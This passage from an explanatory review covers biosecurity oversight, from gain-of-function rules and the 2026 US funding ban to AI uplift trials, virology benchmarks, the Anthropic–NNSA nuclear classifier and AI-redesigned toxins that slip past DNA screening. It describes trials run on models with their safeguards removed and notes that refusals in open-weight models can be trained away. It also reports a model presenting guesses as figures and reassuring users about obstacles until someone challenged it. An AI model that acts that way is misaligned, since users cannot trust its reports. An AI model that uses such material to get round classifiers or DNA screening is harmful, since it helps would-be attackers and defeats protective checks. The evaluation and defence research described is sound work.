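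The evidence therefore suggests that the benefit was smaller than supporters claimed in 2012. Experiments on mutations can help specialists interpret a virus they already have, but the early failures in the cattle outbreak were mainly in testing animals and sharing data. No public evidence connects the two papers to an attack, which was the harm opponents feared, although 14 years without one is weak evidence because such an attack would be rare in any case.

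### American rules from 2014 to 2025

After the H5N1 dispute, American policy focused on deciding which experiments to fund, before there were results to withhold. The 2013 rules set new conditions for funding work on H5N1 and 14 other agents. Malakoff and Enserink (2013) reported in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* that some advocates of stricter oversight were still dissatisfied.

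In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, advised on which experiments the pause covered. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained emails from the committee. The group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes work on hybrid coronaviruses that the NIH placed outside its definition of the paused research. Some of the hybrids later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice that carried human genes. Critics say this shows that the definition was too narrow. It also shows how hard it is to classify an experiment by its result before anyone has done it.

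The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a system for reviewing experiments that might create a potential pandemic virus. Few projects went through it. The department kept the reviewers' names secret and did not announce its decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had good reasons. In 2019 journalists revealed that the department had approved a new round of bird flu research by Kawaoka.

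The COVID-19 pandemic added pressure to change the rules, partly because of concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. A policy announced in May 2024 combined the earlier rules and divided the work they covered into research whose results someone could misuse and research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. More studies would need special review, but *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, noted that the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal.

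The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy, and the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

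The order divided even people who wanted stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long warned that such experiments could start a pandemic, cautiously supported it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts said its wording was so broad that it might stop useful, low-risk studies.

### The funding ban of July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28, forbids federal agencies to fund what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes with a biological agent:

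- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting helpful immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first outcome includes the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

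An experiment falls under the ban only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as serious harm to public health, agriculture, the economy or national security. The definition expressly includes an information hazard, so a reviewer could object to an experiment partly because of what others would learn from it, even if the laboratory were perfectly secure.

The 2011 bird flu experiments would almost certainly fall under this ban, because both groups wanted to find out whether H5N1 could spread among mammals. The mousepox experiment is harder to classify. The researchers were trying to control mice, so a reviewer would have had to judge in advance whether there was a substantial risk that the work would defeat a vaccine. Australian scientists disagreed about this even afterward.

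#### The review board

Agencies may still fund research that could potentially produce one of the seven outcomes, but only after a new board reviews it. "Potentially" means that experts would expect the outcome to have more than a trivial likelihood, so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyze the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, they then prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment to keep it from becoming dangerous. The board has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 days in an emergency or urgent national security case. The agency makes the final decision.

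One board will serve the whole government, with officials and specialists in fields that include microbiology, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The policy calls for the board to provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive information. The board may also check up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. This is more open than the 2017 system. But the agencies that fund research will set up the board, and officials may sit on it, so its independence will depend on whom the agencies appoint.

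#### What the ban covers

Earlier rules relied heavily on lists of dangerous agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift in focus from these lists to the possible consequences of the work. Lewis and colleagues had noticed that an experiment could be hazardous without involving a listed organism, and the new approach closes that gap. But judging consequences leaves more room for disagreement than checking a list.

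The ban applies only to federal funding, but institutions that receive such funding for life sciences must check all their life sciences research, regardless of who funds it, and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects each year. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, federally funded scientists must stop at once and notify their funder within 24 hours. An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

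The government only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures, though refusing could affect their chances of getting it later. It acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work by American organizations. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries the government considers a concern and requires a check on oversight in other countries. A foreign government or a private foundation could still pay for a repeat of the H5N1 experiments.

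Purely computational research is exempt too, even if researchers design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once a proposal includes making the agent in a laboratory. A group of officials will monitor research that combines biology and AI. The exemption protects much harmless modeling, but a detailed design can be a data hazard before anyone makes the agent. The ban is therefore better suited to preventing accidents than the spread of attack knowledge.

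The policy also leaves the publication problem of 2011 mostly to the journals. Their editors "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts, and a scientist's safety plan may include warning a publisher before submitting one. But the policy creates no system for giving withheld details to vetted researchers, so editors who received another paper like Fouchier's would again have to improvise one.

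#### The case for the ban and the objections to it

The strongest reason for a funding ban is that an accident or attack with a pandemic virus could harm millions of people who never agreed to the risk. The administration argues that in some cases no likely benefit justifies that risk. According to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that the great majority of biomedical research benefits society and that the new system reserves the closest scrutiny for work with extraordinary risks. Supporters can also point out that the policy does not forbid developing vaccines, drugs and other defenses. A funding decision also comes before the experiment, and so before there is anything to leak. Lewis and colleagues recommended assessing hazards at that stage.

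Microbiologists mostly object to how much the definitions might cover. The ASM (2026), a professional society, supports strong oversight but said that shutting down these broad categories would impede the country's response to infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect, prevent and treat illness (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Research on drug resistance, for example, is hard to classify. Scientists often study how a microbe becomes resistant in order to find a better treatment, and whether a particular study is dangerous depends on the microbe and on what other treatments exist.

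Projects already on hold suggest that this concern is real. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news feature, reports that agencies had paused 40 projects since 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic. However, the projects are paused while officials sort out the rules, and the new board might still allow many of them.

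Lipsitch thought the outcome could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One reason is that a footnote to the definition of dangerous research requires reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harms. Depending on how cautious they are, reviewers could exempt a valuable study from the ban or refuse almost anything that might produce one of the seven outcomes. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and one of Lewis's coauthors, was harsher and thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

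Some hospital infection specialists made a more basic objection. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), Shahbaz Salehi argued that ending this funding weakens the country's main defense, because preventing an infection requires studying it first. Brenna Doran asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The secrecy of the 2017 reviews is a good answer to her first question. Salehi's claim goes further than the H5N1 evidence supports, since much of what health officials needed to know in 2024 came from studying the virus as they found it. But that evidence covers only one virus and one outbreak, so it can't show that enhancing a pathogen is never the best way to prepare for it.

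#### Implementation

The new system was planned to start in mid-November 2026. Agencies had until October 18 to establish the board and until November 17 to tell institutions how to comply, although another passage in the policy gives them 180 days to issue guidance, which would run into January 2027.

NIH said in July that the projects it had flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still listed those projects as paused and told researchers to watch for guidance. By then, some scientists had waited about 18 months to learn whether their work met the government's definition of dangerous research. The ban's effect on useful research will depend heavily on how the board treats these first cases.

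### Botulinum toxin H

The new policy would not have applied to the discovery of botulinum toxin H, because nobody had made the toxin more dangerous. Scientists at California's public health department found it in bacteria from a baby with botulism. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, which are antibodies that neutralize the poison. At the time, scientists recognized seven types of the toxin, labeled A to G, and an antitoxin for one type generally does not work against another.

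In two papers in 2013, the California team reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin. They said its genetic sequence differed substantially from the others and that antitoxins for the seven known types did not neutralize it. Botulinum toxin was already on government lists of potential weapons, and a type without a treatment would be especially worrying. The team asked the journal to let it publish without releasing the sequence, which scientists would normally place in a public database. The journal agreed because no antitoxin was available.

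Withholding the sequence looked responsible. The sequence might have let someone obtain the toxin more easily than by finding the bacteria, and the papers still alerted health officials without it. The team had also considered the hazard before publication, which avoided another long struggle like the one over H5N1.

But the decision to withhold the sequence rested on a finding that few other scientists could check. Researchers outside the team couldn't compare the sequence with those of known toxins, and without the bacteria they couldn't test antitoxins. The team eventually shared the bacteria with other laboratories. In 2015 CDC scientists and their colleagues reported that the toxin was more closely related to known types than the first papers had suggested, and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it, which meant the stated reason for secrecy had been wrong.

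For about two years, health officials had therefore faced a toxin reported to have no treatment, although one already existed. Secrecy did not cause the original error, but it reduced the number of people who could find it or work on an antitoxin. If the first report had been correct, the limit on antitoxin work would have been more serious, because patients would have waited longer for a treatment. Lewis and colleagues observe that the journal restricted the information because there was no countermeasure, and that the restriction made a countermeasure harder to develop.

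The papers also created an attention hazard, which withholding the sequence did nothing to prevent. They publicly reported that doctors could not treat a new botulinum toxin, a claim that might interest a poisoner more than an accurate report would have.

In a commentary on the later results, the microbiologist Keim argued that scientists who identify dangerous research also have a duty to let others work against the danger. He called it unethical to impede competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". A laboratory that holds the only samples of a discovery has a conflict of interest in deciding who may test its claims, even if it is acting in good faith.

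A more open approach would have carried some risk, but probably less than in the other two cases. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst plausible use of toxin H was a terrorist attack, not a global catastrophe, because earlier weapons programs had found even very lethal toxins hard to distribute. Botulinum toxin also does not spread between people. They thought the benefits of at least limited disclosure might outweigh the risks. In their view, an altered smallpox virus could threaten civilization, so publishing information about one would need much stronger reasons.

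The California team could have sent the bacteria and the sequence to two or three independent laboratories before announcing that no antitoxin worked. This would have been a middle course between posting the sequence in a public database and keeping it almost entirely secret. Several laboratories already had the permission needed to handle a dangerous toxin. Testing the claim about toxin H required only a few competent people, whereas health officials in many countries wanted the H5N1 data for surveillance.

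## Trials of how much AI helps would-be attackers

A language model, an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions in ordinary language, may have learned enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Its developers can't tell by inspecting it, so before releasing it they run uplift trials, which compare volunteers who do part of an attacker's work using the model with volunteers who don't have it. These trials can also produce knowledge useful to attackers, because a participant may write a good plan, and the grading key has to list what a good plan needs.

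### How an uplift trial works

Researchers choose a task, usually a proxy task, and randomly assign participants to two groups. One group can use the AI system and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Without random assignment, people who knew more biology might choose the AI group, and researchers would mistake their skill for the effect of the AI. Both groups get the same time. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it, since a grader who expects AI to help may score AI users more generously.

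The uplift is the difference in results between the group with AI and the group without it. If 10 percent of people succeed without AI and 30 percent succeed with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or threefold. The ratio alone can mislead, because a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to five is fivefold even though nearly all attempts still fail.

Researchers also have to estimate how much of the difference is luck. If *p*₁ is the share who succeed with AI, *p*₀ the share who succeed without it, and *n* the number of people in each group, then an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the uplift is:

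(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*]

The interval is roughly the range of true uplifts that fit the data. In a hypothetical example, an AI system triples the success rate on some task, from 10 percent to 30 percent. A company tests it on 20 people, ten with AI and ten without, and gets a typical result of three successes with AI and one without. The measured uplift is 20 points, but the interval runs from about −14 to +54 points. Because the interval includes zero, the company would report no significant uplift. Even with an effect this large, a trial this small would reach statistical significance only about one time in seven.

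If the company had tested 100 people in each group and seen 10 successes against 30, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have been about 9 to 31 percentage points. A trial of that size would detect a difference that large more than 90% of the time. The top of the interval is the most useful number when a trial finds no effect, because the trial could have missed an uplift that large.

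### The first trials, in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, describes one of the first such trials. Teams played attackers and planned a biological attack. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there were 15 teams of three. According to the certification company AI CERTs, each team worked on one of four scenarios for up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Experts rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

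Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives RAND's *p*-value as 0.64. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. RAND concluded that the models available at the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

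The 15 teams were divided among three conditions, with only a handful in each, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The teams also used public versions of the chatbots, which sometimes refused to answer. RAND did not name the chatbots, and it published ratings of the plans instead of the plans themselves. This protected the details, but readers could not tell which models the result applied to or repeat the test on the next version.

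OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of the model with weaker safeguards to reduce refusals. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes this as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. OpenAI published the average scores but not the participants' answers. Readers could reasonably conclude that GPT-4 did not turn students into experts, but they could not rule out that it helped.

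Walsh thought both studies had so many limitations that people should use them to design better research, not treat them as definitive findings. The results also became outdated quickly, because each trial tested particular models and companies released more capable models before anyone could design a better trial.

### Anthropic's 2025 trials and the safeguards that followed

Anthropic's early results were similar. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that a 2024 trial of its model Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift. The results changed with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

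Anthropic described the new trial in the model's system card, a safety document published with each release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent, users of the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and users of Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, each plus or minus 11 to 13 points. Opus 4 users scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group on average, but every participant still made at least one critical error.

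Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk. The fivefold threshold was badly chosen for this trial because the internet group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect scores would have been only four times as high. The uplift estimate was also very uncertain, since comparing opposite ends of the two groups' ranges gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3.

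Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. Biodefense specialists who questioned the model had also found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. With so few participants, it was better to be cautious than to rely on the exact ratio.

Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under stricter protections, described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Automated filters called classifiers check conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous biological help. Anthropic also lists later monitoring of conversations, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and a procedure for responding quickly when someone does. The company tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model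 without the filters. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company still considered itself vulnerable to state-backed attackers.

Anthropic published the average scores and a chart of critical errors, but not the plans, the detailed grading key or participants' conversations with Claude. Outsiders can conclude that Opus 4 helped people write plans that Deloitte rated more highly. They have a harder time telling whether those plans were closer to a working weapon, because that depends on the unpublished grading key.

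Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the trial as an important update to RAND's finding, since models had improved greatly after 2023. That improvement probably explains much of the difference between the two results but may not explain all of it. Anthropic had also removed its model's safeguards, while RAND's teams had to work around refusals.

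### The Virology Capabilities Test

Trials with people are slow, so companies rely heavily on written tests that they can give to a model in a few hours. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio introduced in 2025. Its questions are about practical problems in a virology laboratory, and many include an image. In the current version, each question offers four to ten statements. To get credit, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. There are 16 ways to mark four statements as true or false and 1,024 ways to mark ten, so guessing seldom works.

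The questions are hard even for expert virologists, who averaged 22.1 percent on those in their own fields. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the experts in early 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 58 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's September 2026 system card.

SecureBio leaves explicitly hazardous material out of the test. It shares the questions with AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of posting them online. Keeping them private also prevents developers from training a model on the answers by accident. Outsiders can still compare scores, but only roughly, because companies use different versions of the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the company's model Beam scored 52 percent on the 107 questions that need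 no image. Experts scored 21.1 percent on that set.

A high score shows that a model can diagnose laboratory problems on paper, but researchers have to give the model to beginners to find out whether it helps them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on several sets of computer-based tasks. On the VCT, novices with AI averaged 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for those with only the internet. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement, appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose by a little more than three times.

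The VCT was most useful while models did worse than experts, because a low score was evidence that a model could not replace an expert. Now even freely available models no longer do worse. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other models whose weights anyone can download. On a similar SecureBio test about human pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, all 13 scored above the 31 percent reference point for experts. METR argues that companies now need trials with people because such tests can no longer rule out the danger.

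### Novices in a laboratory

Making a weapon takes laboratory work as well as planning, and that work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people find hard to put into words. The first laboratory trials were too small to show much about whether AI helps with this work. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and found no uplift from AI, but participants in both groups did surprisingly well. That suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many experts believed, although the procedures were fairly basic.

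The largest trial so far took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The group randomly assigned 77 participants to have both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

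The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants knew which group they were in, but the people judging the results did not. Couriers collected the samples under coded names and shuffled the two groups' samples before testing.

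The main measure, announced in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

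The main result offers limited reassurance because so few people finished. The researchers designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis, they combined evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore probably rules out a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate one.

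Hong and colleagues suggest that the novices struggled to get good advice from the models and to recognize when the advice was bad. The models often recommended the wrong genetic material or supplies. Forty percent of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. A group that had practiced with AI for months might have benefited more from the same models.

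The results surprised specialists, who had forecast success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged once they saw the results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. A trial can therefore change estimates of the danger without anyone attempting the dangerous task.

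Active Site had less to withhold than the companies because it had designed the work to be harmless. The participants used a virus that doesn't cause disease, and the tasks were separate, so nobody could combine their products into something dangerous. The researchers published the tasks, the standards for success and their analysis code, and summarized the participants' conversations with AI, so outsiders can check the reasoning in much more detail than they can for a company's trial. A board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of publishing before it approved the paper. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on that board.

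Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for METR that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies released four leading models during the trial. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and using quick tests for models released in between. He says this works only if a company can strengthen a model's safeguards when a later trial finds a problem. A company can't do that once people have downloaded the model's weights.

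### Trials and system cards in 2026

AI companies' assessments became more worrying during 2026. In April, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 out of 1 with its new model Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though graders found none of the plans fully workable. In June, Anthropic judged the uplift from the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to be limited but uncertain. By August, it said the more capable Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift".

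Anthropic is more cautious about what the tests can establish in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known type of biological or chemical weapon, so it treats the model as though it could and applies the matching safeguards. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saved experts meaningful time, and none rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. They also found that it presented guesses as figures and reassured users about obstacles until someone challenged it.

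Anthropic published the rating scales and the spread of scores, but not the scenarios the experts developed. It also says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This is a sensible use of a company's time, but the public may learn less about uplift as models become more capable, when the results matter to people who do not control the safeguards.

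Reflection AI published the most recent trial in November, when it released Beam. The company recruited 20 people with no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were already public. The participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had already reconstructed, and did no laboratory work.

Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's points. Without that person, the Kimi average would be about 1.1, so the trial is very weak evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi.

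The company nonetheless concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support this conclusion because it had no comparison group working without AI. The many scores of zero suggest that most untrained people won't write a good plan in an afternoon, but a real attacker could take months. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6 percent of high-risk biological requests. If it refused as often in the trial, refusals may partly explain the low scores. Anyone with a copy of the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

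Reflection AI used the trial as one reason to rate Beam's biological risk "Limited", which the company defines as no material shift in the offense-defense balance relative to comparable open models. A weakness of this comparison is that if every developer measures its model against those already released, each release can look harmless while the releases together steadily help attackers.

The experts who prepared the grading key left out several requirements of a successful plan so that the key could not guide an attacker. This was prudent, but it could have affected the scores. A participant could get credit for a plan that lacked an essential step, and no credit for including that step. Readers cannot tell which way the omissions moved the result.

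Publishing scores can also create an attention hazard. Reflection AI's report ranks 13 downloadable models by how well they do on several biology tests and how often they refuse dangerous requests. The rankings can help an attacker choose a model, though defenders can also use them to press developers for better safeguards.

### Realistic tests and safe tests

Critics object that harmless proxy tasks miss the hardest parts of making a weapon. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised this question about the kind of tests behind Opus 4's safeguards. The objection applies in some way to every trial described here. Trials based on written plans did not test laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues did test it, but they left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks. None of the trials covered specialized AI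 tools for protein design, which may help experts more than novices.

A trial that leaves out a step can overstate the danger as well as understate it. If AI gives little help with the omitted step, the trial overstates the danger, because a real attacker would still get stuck there. The trial understates the danger if AI helps most with that step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, finds that uplift may be much greater for analysis on a computer than for laboratory work. If so, a trial of computer tasks alone would overstate how much AI helps with the whole process, at least for people who have to do the laboratory work themselves.

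The usual reply to the critics is that more realistic tests create more knowledge of how to carry out an attack. A laboratory trial with a dangerous virus would train dozens of people to make it, and the most successful participant's notebook could serve as instructions for others. Researchers can test AI systems on an isolated copy of real software, but a contagious virus is as dangerous in a test laboratory as anywhere else.

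Two of SecureBio's tests illustrate the dilemma. One measures creativity in biology through questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, which avoids creating a serious information hazard. Anthropic found the scores hard to interpret because nobody knew what score on harmless questions would mean that a model could help design a weapon. The other test is closer to the real danger because models have to design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that sell it. In 2026 Anthropic said it planned to stop reporting this test because it doubted that the scores predicted whether the designs would work, which could be checked only by building them.

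One way to run a trial without producing attack plans is to have participants design a defense. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave biologists paired with AI specialists 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. This is evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise, and the plans would be useful if published. But there was no comparison group without AI, so the evidence depends heavily on the participants' own opinions. An attacker would also need skills that a defender doesn't, such as avoiding detection.

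The greatest weaknesses of the existing trials have little to do with the proxy tasks being harmless, though the critics are right that such tasks have limits. RAND's trial had too few teams, Active Site's had too few people who finished, and Reflection AI's had no group without AI. Researchers could fix all of these with more participants, longer trials and better training in the use of AI, without making the tasks more dangerous. They should do so before accepting the added risk of a closer proxy.

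That advice works less well for teams of experts trying to develop a new weapon. METR points out that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before. A realistic trial would also ask capable people to invent something dangerous. A government that decided it needed such a trial would have to keep the work secret, as the United States did when it tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

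### The nuclear classifier

A private company can't easily test whether its model gives away nuclear weapon secrets, because its staff aren't supposed to know those secrets. Anthropic leaves this testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, under a partnership formed in February 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts began questioning Claude in a top secret computing environment that April. Anthropic believed that no leading AI model had been used in such a setting before.

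After a year of this red-teaming, the two organizations built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The work, which Anthropic described in 2025, was compartmentalized, with each side keeping secrets that the other was not allowed to see.

| | What it knew | What it passed to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Weapon secrets, and how Claude answered its experts | General results, a list of warning signs, example prompts and corrections |
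| Anthropic | How the classifier worked, and what users asked Claude | Access to Claude, and artificial test prompts with the classifier's verdicts |

NNSA made the arrangement possible by writing the list of warning signs so that people at Anthropic could see it and use it to recognize a dangerous question without knowing the answer. To protect its users' privacy, Anthropic wrote artificial prompts based on NNSA's examples instead of handing over real conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. NNSA checked the classifier's output, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

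In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its verdicts were correct. Since its only errors were harmful prompts that it missed, nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful, whereas almost none are in ordinary use.

This makes the absence of false alarms less impressive. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a 45 percent chance of getting all 80 right, but it would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. The classifier did raise some false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a portion of real conversations. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which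 reviews flagged conversations as a group, recognized these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

Compartmentalization protected the secrets, but neither side can check the whole system. Anthropic can't know whether NNSA left a warning sign off the list because it was too secret to share. NNSA doesn't see what users ask, so it can't look for dangerous conversations that the classifier missed. The same arrangement would be harder to set up in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in university laboratories and published papers rather than in a single government agency.

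The public learned much less than either partner. Anthropic does not publish the results of the nuclear tests, and itself receives only general findings from NNSA. Outsiders know roughly how well the classifier detects dangerous questions, but not whether Claude could have given useful answers.

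## AI protein design and DNA screening: the Paraphrase Project

In 2023, researchers led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, found that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that companies that make DNA to order might not recognize them. The researchers, who called their work the Paraphrase Project, told the affected companies in confidence, helped them update their software, and published in *Science* in October 2025. They tried to protect the details of the weakness while still letting other scientists check their work, so a nonprofit holds the most hazardous material and gives it only to applicants it has vetted.

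### How companies screen orders for DNA

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually starts by ordering DNA that encodes it. A company makes the DNA and ships it within days. Most orders are harmless, but some DNA encodes toxins or parts of viruses. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so the order is a good point to check for dangerous DNA.

According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, companies use software to compare ordered sequences with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flag close matches for further review. They also consider whether the customer's institution is legitimate and the stated purpose is plausible. Honest research often requires DNA from dangerous pathogens, so a flag does not prove bad intent.

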